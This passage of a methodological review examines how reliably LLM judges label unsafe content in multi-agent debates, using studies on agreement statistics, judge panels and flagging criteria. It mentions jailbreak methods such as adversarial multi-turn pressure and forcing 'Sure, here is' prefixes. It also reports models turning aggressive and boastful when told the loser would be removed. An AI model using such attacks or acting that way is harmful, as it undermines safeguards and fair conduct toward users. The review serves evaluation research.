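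Six models judged every response: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, and GPT-4o-mini itself. Each judge answered six yes/no questions on whether the response refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings and took account of the user's culture. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two judges. These are the results in English, with raw agreement in brackets.

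| Question about the response | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The question that matters most here, whether the response is safe, produced reasonable agreement on obvious harms and none beyond chance on regulated advice. Translation didn't help. On regulated advice, alpha for safety stayed just below zero in every language. On obvious harms it ranged from 0.61 in French down to 0.42 in Telugu. (The published French and Farsi results for regulated advice are identical on all six questions, which is probably a copying error.)

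Claude Haiku 4.5 may account for most of the disagreement about regulated advice. It labelled most of those answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, seems to have given them all the same safety label in all six languages. Six judges form 15 pairs, five of which include Haiku. If the other five judges labelled every answer safe and Haiku labelled three quarters unsafe, the average agreement would be (10 × 100% + 5 × 25%) / 15 = 75%, close to the reported 73.8%.

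Haiku seems to have applied a stricter definition of "safe", so the disagreement may not reflect uncertainty about these answers. Running all six judges again would reproduce most of the disagreement, but a more precise definition might reduce it.

The better agreement on obvious harms also calls for some caution, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those prompts, so the judges were often labelling refusals, which are easy to label. Judges might well agree less about harder cases, such as debate turns that explain how to defend a database against an attack.

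### Multi-turn conversations and debates

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues) tested judges on text closer to a debate. In each of 15 conversations, one model tried for up to ten rounds to get another to produce harmful content. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the conversation up to each reply and scored that reply from 1 for a hard refusal to 5 for full compliance. A 2 meant a soft refusal, which acknowledges the topic but withholds the details.

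Over 112 rounds, Claude and GPT-5.2 gave the same score 60% of the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 52%, and Claude and Gemini 41%. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume judges are reliable on adversarial conversations. But the judges disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was hard or soft, and a safe/unsafe label doesn't distinguish between the two.

The judges' agreement on a safe/unsafe label can be estimated from the published distribution of scores, if a 4 or 5 counts as unsafe. The three judges gave about 15 such scores in total. Four replies received a 4 or 5 from all three judges, which accounts for 12 of the 15. That leaves about three replies that only one judge scored that high, so all three judges would have agreed on about 109 of the 112 rounds, or 97%.

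This is encouraging, but only four replies were clearly unsafe, and three of those were so blatant that all three judges gave them a 5. The sample can't show how much judges would disagree about unsafe content that is harder to recognise.

RedDebate's published percentages allow only a rough estimate of how often two judges agree on debate turns. By the rebuilt counts, Llama Guard mislabelled about 41 of the 315 turns and GPT-4o-mini about 60. The two judges disagree wherever exactly one is wrong. They would disagree on 19 turns if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on 101 if they shared none. They therefore agree on between 68% and 94% of turns. The figure would be about 77% if their mistakes were unrelated.

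### High agreement with a kappa near zero

On the refusal question about regulated advice, raw agreement was 99.8% but alpha was only 0.40. This happens when nearly every item gets the same label, as is common in safety research.

*ADVERSABENCH* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three judges decided whether a model had failed a task, such as summarising a text in exactly three sentences. They weren't judging unsafe content, but the statistics work the same way. Khandelwal deliberately used a weak model, which failed almost every time. Two of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, agreed on 87% of their verdicts but had a kappa of −0.053.

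The study covers 45 prompts, but the printed percentages fit the 30 prompts of an earlier pilot, with these counts:

| | GPT-OSS 120B: fail | GPT-OSS 120B: pass |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B: fail | 26 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: pass | 1 | 0 |

Llama marked 96.7% of the responses as failures and GPT-OSS marked 90%. Two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.967 × 0.90 + 0.033 × 0.10 = 87.3% of responses. The real judges agreed on 86.7%, so

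kappa = (0.867 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873) ≈ −0.05

Kappa is also very sensitive to individual responses here. If the one response that Llama passed had been among the three that GPT-OSS passed, agreement would have risen to 93% and kappa to 0.47, changing the conclusion from "no better than chance" to "moderate agreement". There are too few passes to tell whether the judges would tend to pass the same responses.

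*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. Kanke asked four models to write misleading arguments, such as personal attacks on an opponent, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini label 23,981 of the responses. One label, "soft refusal", was for responses that supply the misleading argument but surround it with disclaimers that weaken it. About 5% of responses received this label, and the judges agreed on whether to apply it 94.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.45 and AC1 was 0.94.

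AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of items that get the label, averaged over the two judges. With π = 0.05, chance agreement for AC1 is 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.947 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.94. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, which leaves the judges very little room to improve on chance. AC1 assumes that judges guess only on hard items, and that a very uneven split between labels suggests few items are hard.

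AC1 overstates how well the judges agree on the rare label. If each judge used "soft refusal" on 5% of the responses and they disagreed on 5.3%, they both used it on only about 2.35%. So when one judge called a response a soft refusal, the other agreed less than half the time. That is a poor result if the researcher wants to count soft refusals, and the kappa of 0.45 reflects it better.

A judge that never flags anything shows the danger more clearly. If 5% of turns are unsafe, its AC1 with the human labels is 0.95, while its kappa is 0. This could realistically happen in debates. RedDebate's judge flagged so few turns on CoSafe's indirect prompts that a judge could have a high AC1 on those debates without catching any unsafe turns.

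Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all items get the same label. Kanke's two judges, given the same instructions throughout, assessed whether each response contained any misleading argument. Their kappa was 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.7's responses and 0.28 for Grok 4.3's. Claude produced such an argument in about half of its responses and Grok in more than 99%, so there were almost no Grok responses that both judges could label as free of misleading arguments. RedDebate's human-labelled sample has a far less extreme mix, with about 21% of turns unsafe, so its kappa values should be less distorted.

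The safest choice is to publish the four counts behind the agreement figure, as in the table for Khandelwal's judges. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see how often the judges agreed on the rare label.

### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a vote among them can correct some errors that rerunning one judge would not. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, using single responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. They adapted 16 messages from published clinical cases, and four models replied to each. Two people then answered seven yes/no questions about every reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion, and settled disagreements by discussion. This produced 448 human labels.

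Gemini 2.5 Pro matched these labels with a kappa of 0.75, Qwen with 0.68 and Kimi K2 with 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74. The panel was clearly better than its average member (0.66) but no better than Gemini alone. (For comparison, the two people had a kappa of 0.80 with each other before their discussion.)

Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges held the panel back, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the best of three judges is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right 92.8% of the time. If the other two are right only 70% of the time, the majority falls to 86.8%, below the best judge alone. The majority matches the best judge when the other two are right 75% of the time. When judges share mistakes, as real ones do, the vote helps less.

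In a panel of three, the vote can differ from Gemini's verdict only when Qwen and Kimi both disagree with Gemini. This sometimes corrects Gemini's mistakes and sometimes overturns its correct verdicts, and the nearly identical kappas suggest that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The panel's kappa also varied by question, from 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check, to 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or expanded on a delusion. Reese and colleagues attribute the low agreement to that question's abstract wording, which the three judges may have interpreted differently.

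Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report a more favourable result for panels, with improvements in consistency of up to 15%. Their judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions. A judge lost points if it changed its preference when the answers swapped places, or if it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This measure used no human labels, so a panel could become 15% more consistent without getting any closer to people's judgements. The two results are therefore compatible.

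The choice between a panel and a single judge depends mostly on whether human labels are available. Reese and colleagues knew Gemini was their best judge because they had 448 labels to check it against. Without those labels, a researcher might have picked Kimi, and using the panel would have avoided that mistake.

RedDebate's two judges can't form a majority, but a researcher could flag a turn whenever either of them does. According to the rebuilt counts, Llama Guard catches about 40 of the 66 unsafe turns and GPT-4o-mini about 33. Together they would catch at least 40, about 53 (80%) if their misses were unrelated, and all 66 if their misses never overlapped. They would also raise more false alarms, between 27 and 42 on the 249 safe turns, compared with 15 for Llama Guard alone. Whether this is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how many misses the judges share, which the turn-by-turn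 labels would show.

### Judges that debate each other

Judges can also discuss a case among themselves before giving a verdict.

The results here look contradictory. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, found that debate made judges less stable. In their setup, a judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could then revise them. They measured stability by how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one with extra words.

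Working alone, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its verdict 77.2% of the time when the answers swapped places. That fell to 59.4% after one round of debate with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, and was 61.7% after three. But with Llama 3.3 70B as the critic, it was 75.4% after one round, almost the same as without a debate.

A panel with a "meta-judge" did better. The meta-judge reads the verdicts of several judges that haven't communicated with each other. It was about as biased as a single judge when it picked one of those verdicts, but less biased when it wrote its own.

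Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, got good results from debate on a task much closer to safety judging. Their benchmark, HAJailBench, contains 11,100 human-labelled responses to attempts to get harmful content out of 11 models. A critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender argues that it isn't, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. Lin and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompts given to the same small models. It also beat JailJudge, an earlier system that combines several judges, on every model they tried:

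| Model behind the judges | JailJudge, kappa with human labels | Critic, defender and judge, kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o, working alone with the same safety criteria, still did slightly better, with a kappa of 0.76, but the Qwen3-14B version of the debating judges cost less than half as much per response. GPT-4o may also have had a small unfair advantage, because Lin and colleagues sent a human label for review when it differed too much from GPT-4o's score or from that of a DeepSeek judge. The reviewers didn't see those scores, but labels on which a person and both models made the same mistake were never reviewed.

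(Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of −0.006 on the same benchmark, compared with about 0.58 for the unspecified version in RedDebate. HAJailBench's responses come mostly from elaborate attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a warning against assuming that a guard model's results carry over to new kinds of text.)

Several differences in design could explain why debate helped in one case and hurt in the other. Ma and colleagues encouraged their critic to disagree with the judge, whether or not the judge was wrong. When two answers are about equally good, a critic can argue for either, and the judge has no firm standard for rejecting the objection. Lin and colleagues gave each side an advocate and had a separate judge make the final decision. Their system also picked five relevant safety questions before the debate, so the critic and defender had to argue about the same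 things.

Ma and colleagues measured whether a verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, while Lin and colleagues measured whether it matched human labels. A debate could make more verdicts match human labels and still make some of them easier to change. Part of the drop that Ma and colleagues found may also be ordinary variation between runs, because a debate generates more text and so creates more chances for the outcome to change.

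Lin and colleagues' gains may not come only from the debate. Their system first filters out obvious refusals and removes distracting text from the responses, and both steps could help a small model even without debate. They report that a few rounds of debate produced most of the gain. Ma and colleagues saw most of the damage in the first round, so long debates between judges seem to waste money whether debate helps or harms. The fairest test would keep all of Lin and colleagues' other steps and compare debate with a simple majority vote that costs the same.

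## How do the flagging criteria decide what is caught?

A judge catches only what its flagging criteria define as unsafe. Two researchers can run equally good judges on the same debate and report different amounts of unsafe content if one counts insults and the other counts instructions for crimes. The exact wording of the criteria also affects what a judge flags, and judges sometimes apply what they learned in training instead of the definition they receive.

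Researchers have applied different criteria to real debates, but the three experiments that deliberately varied the criteria used single responses, records of agents at work and, for the most part, single prompts.

### Four kinds of criteria

Some criteria target only offensive language, such as insults, slurs and threats, so they would not flag a polite explanation of how to fit a card skimmer to a cash machine.

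Under other criteria, a turn is unsafe if it gives practical help with harm. A judge applying them would flag the card-reader explanation but not a refusal full of insults.

Many guard models flag text that falls under a listed hazard. The list needs a rule about severity, because without one a leaflet on preventing suicide would be flagged as self-harm.

Hostile conduct towards other debaters is a criterion for debates and similar group discussions. It covers belittling the others, boasting, and flattering whoever picks the winner. A turn like this might be harmless outside the debate, but it can make the debate worse.

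Researchers often mix these kinds of criteria. RedDebate's moderation prompt for GPT-4o-mini requires a response to be polite as well as harmless, so the model could flag a response for being rude or for giving instructions for an attack.

### The same four turns under each criterion

Suppose a prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed without the neighbour noticing, and four debaters each write one turn.

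The first debater refuses but restates the request: "I won't explain how to get into your neighbour's shed unnoticed." The second won't help with the lock but adds that weekday mornings are the safest time because most people are at work. The third quotes that advice and objects that it would help a thief. The fourth tells the third that it is too stupid to take part in a debate.

| Turn | Offensive language | Practical help | Listed hazard, any mention | Listed hazard, serious cases only | Hostile conduct |
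|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that restates the request | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Partial help | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Critic quoting the advice | Pass | Depends on the rule for quotations | Flag | Pass | Possibly flag |
| Insult | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

If quotations don't count, the first two criteria each flag one turn in four. Both researchers would report an unsafe rate of 25% without flagging any of the same turns. A hazard list that covers any mention of burglary would give a rate of 75%.

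The critic's turn is the hardest to label because it rejects the advice but still quotes it. A researcher who wants to know whether debaters endorse harm should not flag the turn. One who wants to know whether the text contains usable information might flag it, although here the quotation adds nothing to what the second debater already wrote. Debaters often quote one another, so the judge and the human labellers need the same explicit rule for quotations. Otherwise, some of the judge's apparent errors will only be disagreements about what "unsafe" means.

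When content gives only partial help, a judge has to decide whether it is enough to flag. Knowing that people go to work in the morning is barely useful to a burglar, so a judge who reads "practical help" strictly might not flag it.

### Two criteria in real debates

An early study of safety in debates, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, January 2024), scored offensive language. The researchers paired models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 families and gave them prompts that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models. They made some debaters harmful, for instance by starting an uncensored Llama 2 model's answer with "Sure, here is".

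The answers were scored by Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, and by a Llama 2 classifier trained for the study to label messages offensive or inoffensive. The classifier's score was the probability it gave to "offensive". After two rounds of discussion with a harmless Llama 2 model, the harmful Llama 2 model's average score fell from 0.620 to 0.426 on the classifier and from 0.141 to 0.092 on Perspective. The harmless model's scores rose, but by less.

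The two scorers' results sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one debate, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Perspective score rose from 0.035 to 0.042 while its classifier score fell from 0.199 to 0.171. These changes are small, and Chern and colleagues report no test of whether they exceed chance. But a researcher using only Perspective could have concluded that the debate made the model slightly worse, while one using only the classifier could have concluded that it made the model slightly better.

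The classifier was probably the better guide, since it reached an F1 score of 0.746 on a separate set of labelled chatbot messages, compared with 0.475 for Perspective. But neither scorer was designed to measure whether a response gives practical help. Some of the prompts asked how to process cocaine or install card readers on cash machines, and a polite, accurate answer to either could get a low toxicity score. The study is therefore better evidence about offensive language in debates than about dangerous information.

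Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debaters' conduct in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They told debaters that only one could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". The debaters in the smaller version were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. A separate model scored their answers from 0 to 4 on aggressiveness, puffery (grand, unverifiable claims), incendiary tone and sycophancy, and quoted the most representative sentence for every score above 0.

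| Task and kind of debate | Aggressiveness | Puffery | Incendiary tone | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays, ordinary debate | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Persuasive essays, one winner | 1.17 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| Research proposals, ordinary debate | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Research proposals, one winner | 1.59 | 2.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.15 |

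The threat of removal raised the average score more than fourfold on both tasks. A judge that scored only sycophancy would have found a slight decrease. The average scores for the two competitive debates are almost identical, although the essays were far more incendiary and the research proposals contained more boasting.

These criteria catch turns that most guard models would pass, including two of the sample passages that would not help anyone commit a crime. One calls the other debaters' privacy plans "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric", and the other urges readers to legalise cultured meat before it is too late.

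The definition of aggressiveness is very broad. It covers mocking or insulting opponents instead of answering their arguments, but also treating their ideas as "incomplete or inferior", which debaters have to do whenever they disagree. This is why the critic in the invented debate might be flagged for hostile conduct. Ma, Ma and colleagues report no human check of the scores, so some of the measured aggression could be ordinary criticism. The comparison between the two kinds of debate is more reliable than the scores because the same judge scored both, but competition may also have produced more legitimate criticism.

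### Rewording the same rule

Phrasing the same criterion differently can change the result. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six told the judge to check the response claim by claim, and six asked for one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona, and each of the four resulting combinations had three wordings.

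The judge applied every prompt to six models' single responses to HarmBench's 400 requests. For DeepSeek V3, these were the shares of responses that it labelled harmful:

| Instructions to the judge | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall assessment, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
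| Overall assessment, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

DeepSeek's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. Most of that swing appeared among the three prompts in the first row, which use the same method and persona and differ only in wording. Their rates varied by 20.1 points before rounding. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain swings this large. Random changes mostly cancel out over 400 responses, but for five of the six models the third wording gave the highest rate in every row. Zhang points out that the third persona was a "seasoned content safety specialist", which may have made the judge stricter. But the third wording also gave the highest rates in the prompts without a persona, so the persona can't be the whole explanation.

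The ranking of the models was fairly stable at the extremes, with DeepSeek always the least safe, but the order in the middle could change with the prompt. GLM-5 had a lower harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (15.0% against 16.8%) and a higher one under another (7.9% against 5.8%). The size of the differences also changed, even when the order stayed the same. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was about 10 points under the most lenient prompt and 32 under the strictest. A debate study that uses one fixed prompt for all its methods will avoid some of this problem, but its reported improvement could still be several times larger or smaller with another wording.

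Most of the overall swing came from a single category, copyright, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. The next largest swing was 5.4 points for misinformation. Cybercrime moved by 3.5 and harassment not at all. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a swing of 11.9 points. If each of the other six categories had moved by its full amount in the same direction, together they would have contributed only about 2.7. Copyright must therefore account for at least three quarters of the total. (This is approximate, because the published category averages imply a mean harmful rate of 9.4%, while the rates for the 12 prompts average 12.2%.)

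Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether some of these responses, such as a paraphrase of a copyrighted text, are harmful. The definition also fits copyright badly, because a reproduced song lyric doesn't give anyone actionable information for causing harm. The judge therefore had to interpret how the rule applied. For debates about break-ins or hacking, rewording would probably make a difference of a few points, not 24. Researchers who use HarmBench in debates should report copyright prompts separately.

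Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it isn't clear which of the 12 prompts was most accurate. No independent reviewer checked that the wordings meant the same thing.

### From strict to lenient rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and records of agents at work, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. One kind of rewrite changed the grammar, another used synonyms, and a third moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning on six points, including scope and exceptions.

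To allow for variation between runs, Weng and colleagues also ran each judge three times with the policy unchanged. They subtracted the share of verdicts that differed between those runs from the share that differed after a rewrite. A negative number in the middle three columns below means a rewrite changed fewer verdicts than a rerun.

A separate test on 200 records switched from a strict policy to a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, the strict policy might forbid "any violation", while the lenient one might forbid only "clear and significant violations".

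| Judge | Changed on a rerun | Extra changes: grammar | Extra changes: synonyms | Extra changes: moved exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

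Switching to lenient rules changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, 515 went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe, which shows that the verdicts depended on the policy.

Weng and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes to the criteria "with comparable strength". Even for Gemini, the judge most affected by rewording, the lenient rules changed 35% of verdicts, while rewrites with the same meaning changed about 8%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they tested, rewording had no measurable effect beyond ordinary variation between runs.

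They also report that between 18% and 43% of changed verdicts in the rewriting tests were "unreasonable", meaning that the case was clear and the rewrite preserved the meaning. This is less bad than it sounds, because about 30% of changes would count as unreasonable even if they happened completely at random. Half of the records in the main sample were clear cases, and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning (the other two altered it slightly), which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 31%.

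The effect of moving the exceptions is more worrying, since it appeared in three of the five judges. Part of the effect may come from a real change in emphasis. In one example, the original rule forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorisation. The rewrite allows the same things but begins by stating that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified authorisation.

A changed verdict can also be a better one. In one record, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge labelled the record unsafe every time under the original policy. After Weng and colleagues moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the judge correctly labelled the record safe. A judge that flagged the first turn of the invented debate would be making the same mistake as this judge made under the original policy.

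It is also hard to tell whether the lenient rules changed the right verdicts. The score for direction doesn't show this, because a judge that flagged everything under the strict policy and nothing under the lenient one would get a perfect score. People had labeled each of these records twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues chose the full sample so that the two labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records kept that balance, and the judges' two policies matched the people's two standards, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141, so at least 41 of its changes would be on records where people's labels stayed the same. Claude Haiku changed 64, so it would have missed at least 36 changes.

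A judge's stability can also depend on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under the main policy but the most affected under a second policy that was organised differently. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the criteria they intend to use.

### Definitions that conflict with a judge's training

The third experiment had much less encouraging results. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety definition with five categories, including self-harm, sexual content, and violence and hate. Serious content in any category was unsafe, and neutral information was safe. They then altered the definition in two ways. Version A made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. Version B made any mention of a category unsafe, even a question about where to find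 resources on self-harm.

Alloula and colleagues could work out the correct labels under the new definitions because people had recorded the category and severity of each text. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. Even if all of those changes were correct, the judges made no more than a third of the changes they should have.

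The next table gives the judges' average balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a judge's accuracy on unsafe texts and on safe texts. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| What the judges labelled | Original definition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 67.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Responses to multilingual prompts | 72.6% | 68.9% | 68.4% |
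| English prompts with recent slang or news | 66.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Responses to those English prompts | 65.7% | 66.8% | 62.1% |
| Responses from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark | 78.2% | 80.2% | 73.2% |

Accuracy fell in eight of the ten comparisons. On multilingual prompts, version B left the judges only slightly better than chance. (Sorry-Bench has its own categories, so its two altered definitions differ from the others.)

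When Alloula and colleagues removed the definition, the judges' accuracy stayed within about two points of its original level. The judges had apparently learned a similar definition in training and were using that one. A debate researcher could therefore write careful criteria, get reasonable agreement with human labels and wrongly conclude that the judge had followed the criteria. Running the judge once without the criteria would be an easy way to check.

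Most judges did very well with an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe, so difficulty with instructions in general doesn't explain the result. But the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of harmful prompts, which counted as safe under this definition. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard struggled even on ordinary texts about sport, possibly because their developers had trained them so heavily on a fixed set of hazards.

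Alloula and colleagues also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and removed every mention of safety, while keeping the rules the same. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered definitions. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons, including a rise from 57.5% to 68.1% on multilingual prompts under version A, but it fell from 68.4% to 49.4% on responses to multilingual prompts under version B. The relabeling needs testing against human labels before anyone relies on it.

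### Do the second and third experiments conflict?

When the rules changed, judges changed up to 70.5% of their verdicts in one experiment and about 5% in the other. The raw percentages aren't comparable, because different shares of verdicts needed to change. That share may have been about half in the agent records and was just over 15% in the multilingual prompts.

All five judges in the agent experiment changed at least 32% of their verdicts, while the 13 judges in the other experiment made at most a third of the changes they should have. The judges mostly ignored Version B even though it was simply a stricter version of the original definition, so the difference can't be explained by saying that judges can follow a stricter or more lenient version of a rule but not a new rule.

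A better explanation is that written rules influence a judge most in cases where training has not given it a strong tendency toward either label. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many records on which a strict person and a lenient person would disagree. Version B told judges to label neutral information about self-harm unsafe, which goes against what developers train models to do. The ball-sports rule was easy to follow because training had not taught judges whether to label football unsafe.

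The Sorry-Bench results offer some support for the idea that judges apply a changed definition less accurately when it conflicts with their training. Alloula and colleagues tested two altered definitions, each of which made two of four groups of requests safe. Accuracy rose by two points when the exempted groups were unqualified advice and potentially inappropriate topics, but fell by five when they were unqualified advice and help with crimes. The texts and judges were the same and the two changes were similar in form, but only the second required judges to accept something that their training strongly opposes. The rise doesn't prove that judges followed the first definition, since they may already have considered much of that content safe.

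The choice of judges could also be part of the explanation. The two experiments had no judges in common, and the one with agent records used mostly newer models. Settling the question would require testing the same judges with both kinds of change on the same texts and scoring their verdicts against human labels.

The explanation suggests that a debate judge will probably follow a rule about how much detail counts as practical help, where many cases are borderline. It may not follow a rule to leave explicit attack instructions unflagged because a critic is quoting them. Nobody has tested either prediction on debate turns.

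### Where to set the cut-off

Some judges return a score, and the researcher must choose a cut-off above which a turn counts as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off can only add flags, so sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same.

Take the earlier invented example of 100 turns, 20 of them unsafe, and suppose that the judge now gives each turn a score from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.5 produces the same results as before, and the other two rows are new:

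| Cut-off | Unsafe turns flagged (of 20) | Sensitivity | Safe turns flagged (of 80) | False-alarm rate | Share of all turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 2.5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 80% | 8 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 95% | 32 | 40% | 51% |

The judge and the debate are the same in every row, but the reported unsafe rate ranges from 12% to 51%. The true rate is 20%.

The lower the cut-off, the more false alarms come with each extra catch. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 catches six more unsafe turns and adds six false alarms. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more and adds 24 false alarms, or eight for each extra catch. This second step is worth taking only if missing an unsafe turn is at least eight times as bad as flagging a safe one. If only 5% of turns were unsafe, the same step would add 38 false alarms for each extra catch. A cut-off that works well for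 HarmBench debates could therefore be a bad choice for CoSafe debates, where unsafe turns seem to be much rarer.

A cut-off for one scorer can't necessarily be reused for another. In the debates that Chern and colleagues studied, no debater's average Perspective score was above 0.18, while their own classifier's averages reached 0.826. A cut-off of 0.5 would probably flag very few turns with Perspective and many with the classifier. To compare the two fairly on labelled messages, they set each scorer's cut-off at the 60th percentile of its scores on a separate part of the dataset, so that 40% of those messages counted as toxic. This puts both scorers on a similar scale, but the researchers chose the 40% figure, so it doesn't measure how much of the content is toxic. If the percentile were recalculated for every debate method, each would come out 40% toxic, even one that had removed most of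 the toxic content.

For the debates themselves, Chern and colleagues reported average scores without a cut-off. This avoids an arbitrary choice but makes the results harder to interpret. An average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of answers were extremely offensive and the rest harmless, or that every answer was mildly doubtful.

Judges that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" have no visible cut-off, but the wording of their instructions can work like one. Zhang's third wording raised the harmful rate for nearly every model, much as a lower cut-off would. A researcher who has human labels should choose the wording and any cut-off on one set of debates and measure the judge's accuracy on another. Settings chosen to fit particular turns usually look better on those turns than on new ones.

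## Should the judge label single turns or the whole debate?

In most studies the judge should label every turn. Researchers can later combine turn labels into a verdict on the debate, but they can't recover turn labels from a single verdict on the whole debate. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining labels. Asad and colleagues applied three rules to the same responses and got unsafe rates of 32.4%, 42.8% and 53.1%. It is less clear how much of the earlier debate the judge should read before labeling a turn.

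Only RedDebate provides evidence from actual debates on this question. The other experiments used spoken dialogues, attacks spread over several user messages, and long conversations in which one model pressed another for harmful content.

### What each unit can miss

Suppose the prompt for a debate is how to steal parcels from a neighbour's porch. One debater mentions that deliveries on the street arrive around noon. Another says that most people there work until six, and a third says that a hedge hides the porch from the road. Each remark is harmless on its own, but together they amount to a plan for the theft.

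A judge that reads each turn alone would probably pass all three. It would help a little if the judge also saw the prompt, as GPT-4o-mini did in RedDebate, because a remark about delivery times looks worse next to a question about theft. A judge that sees one turn at a time also has trouble with turns that refer to earlier ones, such as "Do what the second debater suggested, but an hour earlier", which contains nothing unsafe by itself.

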